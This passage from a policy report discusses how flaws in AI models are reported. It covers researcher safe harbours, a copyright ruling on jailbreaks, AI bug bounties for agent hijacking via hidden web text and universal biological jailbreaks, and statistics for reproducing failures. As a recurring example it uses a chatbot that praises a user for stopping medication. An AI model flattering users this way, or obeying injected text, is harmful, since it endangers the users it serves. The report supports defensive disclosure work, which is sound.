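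In return, researchers would have to test only systems within scope, report vulnerabilities promptly, avoid disrupting services and leave other people's data alone. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal.

After seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. For instance, it is unclear whether a journalist testing for bias is doing academic research.

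### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for a section 1201 exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and the petition's supporters wanted it to cover "AI trustworthiness research" more broadly. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it.

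The Register did not object to the research, which she called valuable and probably non-infringing. Her main reason, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), was that section 1201 probably doesn't prohibit it in the first place. She considered three barriers that researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account is still using valid credentials. Most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention.
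- **Rate limits.** These restrict how often someone can send requests, and do not control access to a copyrighted work in the sense the law requires. Someone who slows down to stay within the limit is also complying with it.
- **Safeguards.** Filters and safety training are not locks of the kind the law protects, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through them in ordinary use. As far as the evidence showed, a system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt.

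The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. It thought using a prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention, and it supported an exemption.

The Register found no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201, and noted that the 2024 safe-harbour proposal contained none. One study in the record left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. The suspension resulted from Baidu's control over its own service, and a copyright exemption would not have prevented it. The Register also worried that an unnecessary exemption would imply that similar research outside it was illegal.

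As a fallback, the telecommunications agency asked the Register to read the existing security exemption as covering some tests for biased or discriminatory outputs. The Register declined. Nobody had asked to expand that exemption through the required process, and its conditions on lawful acquisition or permission would probably have excluded most of the researchers anyway.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Register's reasoning despite the refusal. That seems fair, although she ruled on a limited record and a court could disagree with her. Her conclusion also doesn't cover other laws, and she stressed that she wasn't approving of researchers who return after a ban. If the ban included a clear written order to stay away, the Justice Department's policy would treat their later access as unauthorised.

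### Protections offered in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* renewed the call for a safe harbour, which would protect researchers unless there was evidence that they had broken the company's rules of engagement. The company would have to show that a researcher broke the rules, whereas under a "sole discretion" clause it can decide for itself whether the researcher is protected.

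HackerOne (2026) launched a separate safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three promises about good-faith research on AI systems that it owns or controls:

1. It will exempt the research, on a limited basis, from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it.
2. It will not bring legal action against the researcher or report them, even for bypassing the system's protections.
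3. If someone else takes legal action, it will make known on request that the research was in good faith, as far as it has the information.

The research can concern "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is much broader than the Justice Department's wording. Researchers must still try to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. This last condition fits some AI harms badly. An audit of a CV-ranking model mainly helps job applicants, but the user is the employer, so a company that disliked the audit could argue that it fell outside the definition.

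HackerOne's text also contains no promise to keep or restore a researcher's account. The exemption from the terms of service removes one reason for a suspension, but an automated system may still block someone who sends hundreds of dangerous-looking requests. Companies must opt in to the AI statement, while new programmes get the security version by default. Adopting the AI statement doesn't add any systems to the list that a company invites people to test.

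Evaluators have also begun to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organisations that test AI models, published a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Developers can hold evaluators to that policy, but the requirement does not by itself give evaluators legal protection.

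Transluce, a non-profit research lab that presented the forum's launch, reserves the right in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) to give no advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbour or have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This puts pressure on developers to protect researchers if they want private warnings about flaws. The risk is that a flaw becomes public before it is fixed, and users suffer because of how the developer behaved.

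### Evidence that is illegal to possess

No company can authorise a crime, and this matters most for sexual images of children, which image and video generators are particularly prone to producing. A tester would normally show that a safeguard had failed by saving the output and sending it to the developer. But possessing or submitting such an image may be an offence, even if the image is synthetic. These are often strict-liability offences, so a good motive is no defence.

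Reporting forms offer little help to people who come across such a failure. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the twelve reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, the AI Incident Database's, included guidance on this material. A form that asks for screenshots without such guidance could lead a well-meaning person to commit a second offence. Google's vulnerability programme does direct researchers to a separate route for illegal content.

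FLARE-AI's form has a question near the start about whether the report involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes, the normal submission stops and they are directed to the appropriate authorities. This protects the reporter, but it doesn't permit anyone to test whether a model's safeguards work.

Legal protection for testing whether AI models can generate illegal content probably requires legislation. Longpre and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments issue clear guidelines for such testing, with safe harbours where appropriate, and noted that testers may need a statute to be sure of protection from prosecution. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse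 images. An independent researcher without that authorisation would still be at risk of prosecution.

### Could a safe harbour protect misuse?

For other dangerous outputs, developers worry that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. The Copyright Office had a similar concern about letting people test services without permission, citing the risk of abuse and the cost of large numbers of queries, which might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap access.

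Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour depends on what people do, not what they call themselves. A company or court can examine afterwards whether someone followed the rules and reported what they found, and a criminal would fail that test. This argument works well for lawsuits but is weaker against account suspensions, because a developer has to decide whether to block a request for a weapon recipe before it knows what the person will do with the answer.

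Advance registration would help with this. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, non-profits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could vet researchers and give them access through identifiable accounts. The vetting organisation would be responsible for any misuse. Meta already shares social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Independent vetting makes it harder for a developer to admit only friendly researchers, although the developer could still choose very few partners.

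Registration does little to help people who find flaws by accident, such as a user whose chatbot praises them for stopping their medication. They need a fair way to appeal a suspension, which is why the 2024 proposal includes one.

Limits on publication can reduce the remaining danger. The jailbreak researchers whose work the Copyright Office reviewed often showed only a few examples, or shortened the harmful parts. But a developer could use the same limits to hide embarrassing results. SecureBio, an evaluator that follows AEF-1, withholds hazardous biological details but gives developers no authority to remove unfavourable findings. When it redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

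## Paying outsiders to find flaws

A bug bounty gives people a reason to spend weeks testing a system, which legal permission alone does not. Netscape, which made an early web browser, ran a forerunner of today's bounty programs in 1995. In 2025 Google alone paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

### From scope to payment

A typical bounty works like this:

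1. The company publishes its scope: the products it wants people to test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the kinds it won't.
2. A finder sends a private report with the steps needed to reproduce the flaw, usually including a working demonstration.
3. The company's engineers triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real and how much damage an attacker could do with it.
4. They look for earlier reports of the same underlying problem. A finder who comes second usually gets nothing.
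5. They set a price, starting from a published table.
6. The company pays, often on condition that the finder keeps the details private until it agrees to publication.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) describes how Google sets its bug bounty rewards. Google's table gives a maximum reward for each combination of target and vulnerability type. Reviewers then raise or lower the amount based on factors such as the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Most reports don't lead to a bug that a product team has to fix.

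The company pays only for results, so finders go unpaid for searches that turn up nothing. It also gets testers with skills and habits that it could never hire all at once. But a finder who may lose the reward to someone faster has a reason to look for shallow flaws and report them quickly. Finders also have no financial reason to examine anything the company left out of scope, however dangerous it is.

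### What bounties find, and what higher rewards buy

A bounty is more useful if outsiders find different flaws from staff. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared the two groups using 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders and staff reported significantly different types of weakness, in different components and at different levels of severity. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned the versions that ordinary people use, compared with 50% of staff reports.

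About 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox reports were duplicates. Outside finders usually aren't paid for a duplicate, but the company learns from it that attackers could probably find the flaw too.

It is less clear whether bounty hunters find the flaws attackers use. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. In Chromium, 71% of the exploited flaws were of high severity, compared with 45% of outsiders' reports. Atefi and colleagues suggest that companies should steer hunters towards the kinds of flaw attackers exploit. But the sample is small and attackers naturally choose severe flaws, so the gap may not mean that hunters are looking for the wrong flaws.

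Bounties also yield less over time. Maillart (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in a programme. The probability of finding a bug falls roughly as time since launch to the power of −0.4, so each time a programme's age increases tenfold, the probability drops to about 40% of its earlier value. A programme therefore needs to keep attracting new researchers, but new programmes draw researchers away from older ones.

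The best evidence on price comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. It left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used two Google programmes whose rewards hadn't changed.

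The monthly number of bugs rose by about 13, or 37%, but the tests for a sudden jump in July 2024 were inconclusive, so the rise may have had other causes. The evidence is stronger for the most valuable reports. The number of Tier 0 bugs rose by three a month, and bugs from reports that reviewers rated exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The comparison programmes showed no similar rise.

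Wang and colleagues express the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. For the exceptionally good reports it was 1.34, so their number grew faster than the reward, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39, and the true figure could be well below 1. For bugs of high or critical severity the elasticity was only 0.24. The average payment for these bugs more than tripled, from about $2,290 to $7,560, while their number rose by 55%. On those averages, each additional severe bug cost Google roughly $17,000, because the company also paid more for the bugs it would have received anyway.

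The higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers, though not more newcomers overall, and drew experienced researchers towards the better-paid targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to the size of the reward, but that most participants find flaws incidentally and hardly respond to it. Wang and colleagues all did this work at Google Research, using the company's private data. They ended the main study in 2024, partly to avoid the effects of AI bug-finding tools, so their results may not describe the market today.

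*Hacking for Good*, a thesis based on HackerOne's data, found a weaker response, with a median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. This means a 10% higher reward brings 1% to 2% more reports. The two results are compatible, since Google's higher figures are for its most valuable bugs. A company that raises all its rewards will probably pay a lot more for slightly more reports.

### Early contests for AI flaws

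Twitter ran the best-known early bounty for flaws in an AI system. Users had noticed that its tool for cropping preview images seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. In 2021 Twitter released the model and offered prizes for demonstrating harms it could cause. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 by generating artificial faces and altering them in small steps, which showed that the model favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) notes that the entrants built on what everyday users had already observed, but that taking part relied heavily on technical skill.

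The contest showed that outsiders can demonstrate a bias well enough to be paid for it. But Twitter had fixed the prizes in advance, so it only had to rank the entries, not decide what each bias was worth. It had also begun to move away from automatic cropping, so it didn't have to choose how to repair the model.

Larger public events followed at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In 2023, about 2,200 people spent short sessions trying to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave, for points rather than bounties. In 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. This resembled the proposal by Cattell and colleagues to judge a model against its developer's description. It also avoided the problem of repair, since a document is much easier to correct than a model.

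By 2025, AI flaws had become a regular part of commercial bounty work. Valid reports of them grew 210% in the year to June 2025, according to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report*. About 65% of the increase concerned security problems, such as hidden instructions that hijack a model, and 35% concerned safety.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It runs beside an older security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The safety programme covers three areas:

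- **Agents.** A report can show that a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, that an agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, or that it takes some other harmful action. This includes risks from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link models to outside services.
- **Proprietary information.** This covers model outputs that reveal secret information about how the model reasons, and other leaks of OpenAI's confidential information.
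- **Accounts and the platform.** Examples are getting round controls on automated use, or evading a suspension or ban.

Only the first area is mainly about harm to users. A leaked trade secret hurts OpenAI, and a way around a ban may hurt the company or the public.

To qualify, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves reviewers from investigating failures they may not be able to reproduce, but it also excludes some serious attacks. Hidden text on a busy web page can leak many people's email even if it hijacks only one agent in ten.

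Reports of other harmful actions by agents must show "plausible and material harm". OpenAI may also reward flaws outside the listed areas, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek reports that the top reward is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear steps for reducing the risk. OpenAI keeps discretion over every payment.

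Requiring a discrete remedy suits software better than models. Someone who reports that an agent sends email without asking can propose a confirmation step. Someone who reports that a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication can show how this leads directly to harm, but the cause may be a general tendency to agree with people. OpenAI could reduce that tendency by retraining the model, though retraining is hardly a discrete remedy. The person who reported the flaw might therefore be paid nothing because it is too general to fix easily.

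Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI gives the examples of making a model use rude language or provide information that anyone could find with a search engine. It makes an exception for some dangerous subjects through private campaigns, and in July 2026 it turned its campaign on biological risks into a permanent private programme. OpenAI (2026) raised that programme's reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that defeats the company's entire biosafety challenge. Applicants must give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

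### Anthropic, Google and Mozilla

Anthropic runs a similar private programme. Its top reward for a universal jailbreak was $15,000 in 2024, when it first tested an unreleased safeguard this way, and $25,000 in another round the following May (Anthropic, 2025). It is now $35,000 under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The increases might mean that the safeguards have become harder to break, or that the companies are competing for the same few experts. It is hard to tell, because neither company's announcement gives the number of people who have won.

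Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by Anthropic's current classifiers. They have to find one technique that gets detailed answers across the set. Anthropic then grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale. The bounty is workable because Anthropic judged impact in advance, when it decided which answers would be dangerous, so finders and reviewers have a mostly technical task.

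Participants may say that they take part in the programme, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one. There are good reasons not to publish a way to get help with biological weapons, but this restriction also prevents independent experts from checking whether a repair worked.

Anthropic takes reports of other flaws through separate programmes. In May 2026 it moved ordinary security reports from its old disclosure programme to a bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). After the later dispute over the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, it also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that make a model give dangerous help with hacking.

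Google launched a separate bug bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. Two Google executives, Kotsovinos and Flynn, announced it in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025) and said that Google had already paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues. An invitation-only event in Tokyo that April had produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 total includes the Tokyo rewards, nearly all of it came from that event.

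Google's new programme pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report harmful content through the feedback button in the product, which records the model version and context that its safety teams need. These reports give Google better evidence than a screenshot would, but they don't qualify for a reward.

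Mozilla's 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN, differs from the others because it pays for flaws in other companies' models. Under terms updated in October 2026, a finder can first send a short summary and learn within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would earn. 0DIN also pays for some duplicate reports. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they share the reward. For a minor flaw, the second finder gets half the usual amount and the third gets a fifth.

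0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, $5,000 for manipulating the data it uses or produces, and $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. An expert with a universal jailbreak for biological questions would do better to apply to the developer. 0DIN also rejects some jailbreaks, such as those that get information about illegal drugs from Claude models.

A third party that buys flaw reports can accept ones that a developer would rather not receive, but it needs its own source of income. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, 0DIN offers business customers nearly 500 tests based on bounty submissions it has not yet made public. This lets customers protect themselves early, but it also gives Mozilla a commercial reason to keep flaws unpublished. Mozilla does release some of the findings for free.

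| Programme | Main targets | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
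| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse flaws in Google's AI products | $20,000 | Public |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Flaws in many companies' models and applications | $15,000 | Public |

A bounty programme's scope also determines who is responsible for a failure. OpenAI will pay for reports of hidden text that hijacks an agent. GitHub generally won't pay if the user chose to give the text to an AI tool, because it regards trusting that content as the user's decision. If an agent leaks an inbox after its user asks it to summarise a web page, OpenAI could therefore treat the fault as its own responsibility while GitHub treats the same fault as the user's.

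### Could a bounty price a bias or a slow harm?

None of these programmes lists a reward for finding an unfair CV ranker, but a bounty for bias is possible, at least where the bias shows up as avoidable error. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) sets out a method in which the finder submits a rule that picks out a group of people and a model that makes better predictions for that group than the company's model does. The company checks the claim on its own data and, if it holds, uses the finder's predictions for that group. Because the finder must supply a better model, each valid submission includes a fix, and the method excludes errors that no model could have avoided, such as failing to recognise a face in a photograph that is too blurred.

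But suppose an employer trained its CV ranker to predict past hiring decisions by managers who discriminated. A model that predicts those decisions perfectly will discriminate too, and no finder can beat it under the bounty's rules. Before the bounty starts, somebody has to decide what the model should predict, which can't be determined mathematically.

The reward would also be hard to set. A software flaw often threatens the developer as well as its customers, so the developer can estimate what a report is worth to it. A biased CV ranker harms job applicants, who aren't the developer's customers. If the reward reflected only the developer's expected loss, it would probably be too low. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes a related concern in the literature, that companies running their own bias bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results.

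Dependence on a chatbot is a worse fit for a bounty. A single conversation can't prove that some users rely on a chatbot so heavily that they stop seeing friends. A researcher would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot, since lonely people may also be more likely to start using one. Because a bounty pays only for finding a flaw, researchers would earn nothing for a careful study that found no effect, and would have a reason to look for the most alarming result. A grant would be better, because it pays for the study whatever the result.

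A slow social harm, such as the loss of junior jobs in which people learn a profession, may have a cause that no company can fix alone. A bounty could still pay for reports of smaller flaws that contribute to such harms. For example, a developer could reward people for identifying messages that pressure users to continue a conversation, and then remove those messages. But the number of such fixes would not measure whether people had become less dependent on AI.

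### The flood of AI-written reports

Even a well-designed bounty fails if nobody has time to check the reports. A language model can write a plausible report in seconds, while an engineer may need hours to show that it is wrong. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes submissions that look convincing but contain fabricated evidence. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that good writing used to be a sign of careful work, but reviewers can no longer rely on it.

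Several programmes responded by paying less or closing. According to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), the bounty for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended in January 2026, and Google halted its open-source bounty in October. In March Mozilla shifted Firefox rewards away from flaws that existing open-source tools or its own processes already find (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*, 2026). Google cut its standard rewards for Chrome flaws because AI tools had made it easier to produce detailed reports of little value, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

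In May 2026 GitHub tightened its bounty rules, requiring a working demonstration of real impact and replacing cash with branded merchandise for low-risk findings that led to a fix. It still welcomed AI tools if a person had checked the result. The queue kept growing, and from 27 July GitHub (2026) split the bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one with much higher rewards.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
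|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. In the public programme, people without a sufficient record on HackerOne can make up to four submissions while they establish one. The reward for a flaw now depends partly on who found it. Evidence from Google gives some support to this approach, since experienced researchers and a few skilled newcomers produced most of the increase in valuable reports there. People who find flaws by accident may still report them if the lower reward is enough to justify the effort of writing them up.

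AI-generated reports have also improved quickly. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic used its AI to examine Firefox and sent Mozilla 112 reports, from which Mozilla issued 22 CVEs, 14 of them rated high severity. Most of the other reports described ordinary bugs such as crashes. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account that by May, Mozilla's engineers thought the reports had gone from unwanted "slop" to very good within a few months. But Mozilla was collaborating closely with expert users of the tool. Google halted its open-source bounty five months later, so better models had not solved the problem for programmes that accept reports from strangers.

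*Copilot or Culprit?* examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that reports were more often valid when people had used AI to reproduce or diagnose the bug. The cause may be the people rather than the AI, since those who take the time to reproduce a bug are probably more careful. It also found that maintainers followed up less on reports of bugs that AI had discovered.

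Bounty programs for AI models are harder to protect from this flood. A report may consist of a conversation, which the sender could have invented or picked from a hundred otherwise harmless ones. Even if reviewers can reproduce it, they still have to judge whether the model's answer was harmful.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the work of checking reports manageable in their biology programmes by choosing the participants and setting the challenge beforehand. But participants then look only for dangers the developer has already thought of, and the main reason to involve outsiders is that they notice other things. GitHub's requirement for a track record would have a similar drawback if AI developers copied it. It would exclude someone whose chatbot praised them for stopping their medication, who has probably never submitted a bug report and may only ever have this one to make.

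## Reporting and reproducing a flaw

When someone reports a software flaw, the supplier usually checks it by reproducing it, so a useful report consists mostly of instructions for doing so. Flaws in AI models are harder to reproduce because the same instructions may work only some of the time, or only until the developer next updates the model.

### What a software report contains

CERT/CC asks finders to report the exact versions affected, how they found the flaw, a proof of concept or steps to reproduce it, and what an attacker could do with it. Finders should also mention any deadline, such as a conference talk, and suggest a fix if they know one. A supplier may delay or reject a report that leaves out too much.

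Triage depends on having enough information to reproduce the flaw. An engineer who can trigger it knows that it exists, can look for the cause, and can later repeat the same steps to check a repair. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* tells analysts to presume at first that a report is credible, since some wasted work is better than turning away a real flaw. If neither the supplier nor an independent analyst can confirm the flaw, the analyst weighs the signs for and against it. A clear attack scenario counts in its favour, while vagueness about versions or a report made up mostly of raw tool output counts against it. Bad grammar doesn't count against it, because many finders are writing in a second language. The presumption of credibility is harder to sustain now that language models can produce reports in seconds.

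CERT/CC also separates whether a flaw exists from what its effects are. An analyst should still judge whether a vulnerability is real when the finder has misjudged its impact, although extreme claims deserve more scepticism.

Many published reports don't contain enough information to reproduce the flaw. In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, by Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, five experienced analysts spent a total of 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory errors in Linux software. They could use only the published information and a set of common-sense defaults. Working from single reports on popular security forums, they succeeded between 4.5% and 43.8% of the time. When they pooled every source they could find on each flaw, they reproduced 54.9% of the errors.

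More than 87% of reports lacked installation options, but the analysts could usually guess those. Reproduction was harder when a report didn't explain how to trigger the flaw (26.4%) or had no proof-of-concept file (11.7%). The analysts then dropped the restrictions and debugged by hand, which raised the success rate to 95.9%. So an engineer who gave up when the instructions failed would have wrongly dismissed about four in ten of these flaws. Suppliers might do better because they know their own code, and the study covered only one type of flaw.

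Mu and colleagues argue that a few required fields would have saved much of this work. *Aligning Core Aspects* (2025) also notes that missing information is especially common on sites where finders can ignore the template.

### What an AI report has to add

A screenshot from the person whose chatbot praised them for stopping their medication wouldn't help the developer much. The same message might get a different answer depending on the model version, the mode and how the person reached the model. Longpre and colleagues point out in the FLARE-AI study that Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking. People use it through Anthropic's website, through its API (the interface for programmers) or inside other companies' products.

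| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model and version | One product name may cover several models that behave differently |
| Mode | A model that reasons at length may answer differently from one that replies immediately |
| Access route | A website may add filters and tools that the API lacks |
| Settings | Temperature, for example, controls how much chance affects the choice of words |
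| System instructions | The company running the product can place text before the conversation that changes the model's behaviour |
| The whole conversation | Earlier messages, uploaded files and stored memories can all affect the answer |
| Time and session identifier | The developer can use them to find its own record of the conversation |
| Attempts and successes | They help distinguish a regular failure from a rare one |

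A programmer using the API can supply most of this, but an ordinary user often can't, because the product hides its system instructions and may not show the exact version. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that outsiders could tell whether a failure came from the training data, user feedback or the system instructions.

For most users, the most valuable thing to include in a report is probably the session identifier, because the developer can use it to look up the rest if it has kept the record. Several developers wanted something easier than typing one in, such as an automatically generated link. A feedback button inside the product can also capture the technical context. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report trying Google's in-product reporting, where they could describe a particular response but could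 find no place to describe the method behind the jailbreak. They also had no way to track what happened to their report.

A report of an AI flaw should also state what the model should have done. The person reporting the chatbot may have to say whether it should have urged them to see a doctor, refused to discuss the subject or simply not praised them.

### When the model changes without notice

Users of a hosted AI model can't install an old version and retest it, as they could with Log4j. The developer can replace the model, adjust a safeguard classifier or rewrite the system instructions overnight without changing the product's name. Cattell and colleagues note that users often can't see which version they are using, and that a problem is no longer reproducible once the developer has fixed it.

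Suppose a finder reports a failure on Monday and nobody can reproduce it on Friday. The developer may have repaired it, or changed something else that happened to hide it. The original answer may have been a rare accident, or the finder may have invented it. An outsider who runs the same prompt can't tell which of these happened. A developer could therefore deny a true report, and would struggle to prove to the public that a false one was false.

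Session records help only if the developer keeps them and people trust the developer to report their contents honestly. Developers could also offer dated model versions that don't change, though the filters around them still might. It would be better still if developers kept old versions, with their filters and instructions, for an agreed period and let an independent body run them. Developers would have to pay for this and restrict access to any version with a known dangerous flaw.

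Models that people can download avoid most of these difficulties, because anyone who keeps a copy and records the settings can repeat the test years later. One example is OLMo, the open model in the DEF CON exercise that *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes.

### How many attempts are enough

Even if the model stays the same, a reviewer who tries an attack once may see it fail by chance. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* requires that an attack that hijacks an agent succeed at least 50% of the time. Applying such a rule requires estimating the true success rate from a limited number of attempts.

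The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how uncertain that estimate is. If an attack succeeds x times in n attempts, p is the observed rate x/n, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Six successes in ten attempts give an interval from about 31% to 83%, so the attack's true success rate might be well above the 50% rule or well below it. Sixty successes in 100 attempts give about 50% to 69%, which is just enough to be reasonable evidence that the attack meets the rule.

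A small test can therefore give the wrong result in either direction. If a reviewer makes ten attempts and accepts any attack that works at least five times, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will fail about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 40% will pass more than a third of the time.

Finders can also mislead themselves by trying many prompts and reporting the best one. Suppose someone writes 200 prompts that each work 20% of the time, and tries each one ten times. On average, about one prompt will succeed six or more times by luck. A report should therefore give the number of prompts tried as well as the number of attempts with the chosen one. The finder or reviewer should then test that prompt again and count only the new results.

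These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same. A hundred attempts in one afternoon through one account may all share a hidden setting, which would make the calculated interval too narrow.

### Failures that are rare but numerous

A failure that happens in one of every 100,000 conversations is far below the 50% threshold, but it would happen about 10,000 times in a billion conversations. That is a large number if the failure is a chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking necessary medication.

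Ordinary testing would probably miss a flaw that appears in about 1 in 100,000 conversations. A reviewer who ran 3,000 typical conversations would have only about a 3% chance of seeing it. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. So 3,000 clean trials show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to a million failures in a billion conversations. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials.

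A good report can make a rare failure much easier to reproduce by identifying when it happens. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 is about stopping medication, and the chatbot praises the decision in half of those. The failure rate across all conversations is 1 in 100,000, but a reviewer who starts a conversation about stopping medication will see the failure about half the time. A failure rate is useful only if the report specifies which conversations or attempts it covers.

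For jailbreaks, it also matters whether the attacker can keep trying. An input that works once in 50 attempts has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100, if the attempts are independent and the developer doesn't block the account.

A single case is sometimes enough to establish a flaw. If a model reveals a real person's private phone number and the developer's records confirm it, the breach has happened even if the model never repeats it. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from failures that are unacceptable even once to mistakes that matter only in large numbers. Where a failure falls on that range depends on what people are willing to accept, so impact governance partly determines how much evidence a finder needs.

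### Why one biased answer proves little

If a CV ranker rejects a well-qualified applicant from an ethnic minority, that single rejection can't show whether the ranker is biased, because it may also reject many equally qualified applicants from the majority. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* warned participants that developers can dismiss single examples, because no one expects a model to be right every time. To show that a finding wasn't a fluke, participants needed a representative set of examples showing a tendency towards the bad behaviour.

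A report of bias has to show that the model tends to treat groups differently. A tester could take 200 comparable CVs and randomly give half of them names associated with one ethnic group and the other half names associated with another. Randomizing the names should make skills and experience similar in the two halves. The tester should use many names from each group, since a single name may also suggest age or social class.

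Suppose the model shortlists 30 of the 100 CVs in one group and 24 of the 100 in the other. The gap is six percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 18, so the result is compatible with no bias or with bias in the opposite direction. With 2,000 CVs in each group and the same shortlisting rates, the interval would be about 3 to 9 points, which would be good evidence that the names affect the ranking. Testing every CV with both kinds of name would usually give a more precise result from the same number of CVs.

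The finder can still skew the result by choosing unusual CVs or reporting only the comparison that showed a gap. Publishing the CVs, the names and every comparison would help. Checking a developer's statistical objections to a report requires access to its data, or at least to the same version of the model.

### What existing forms ask for

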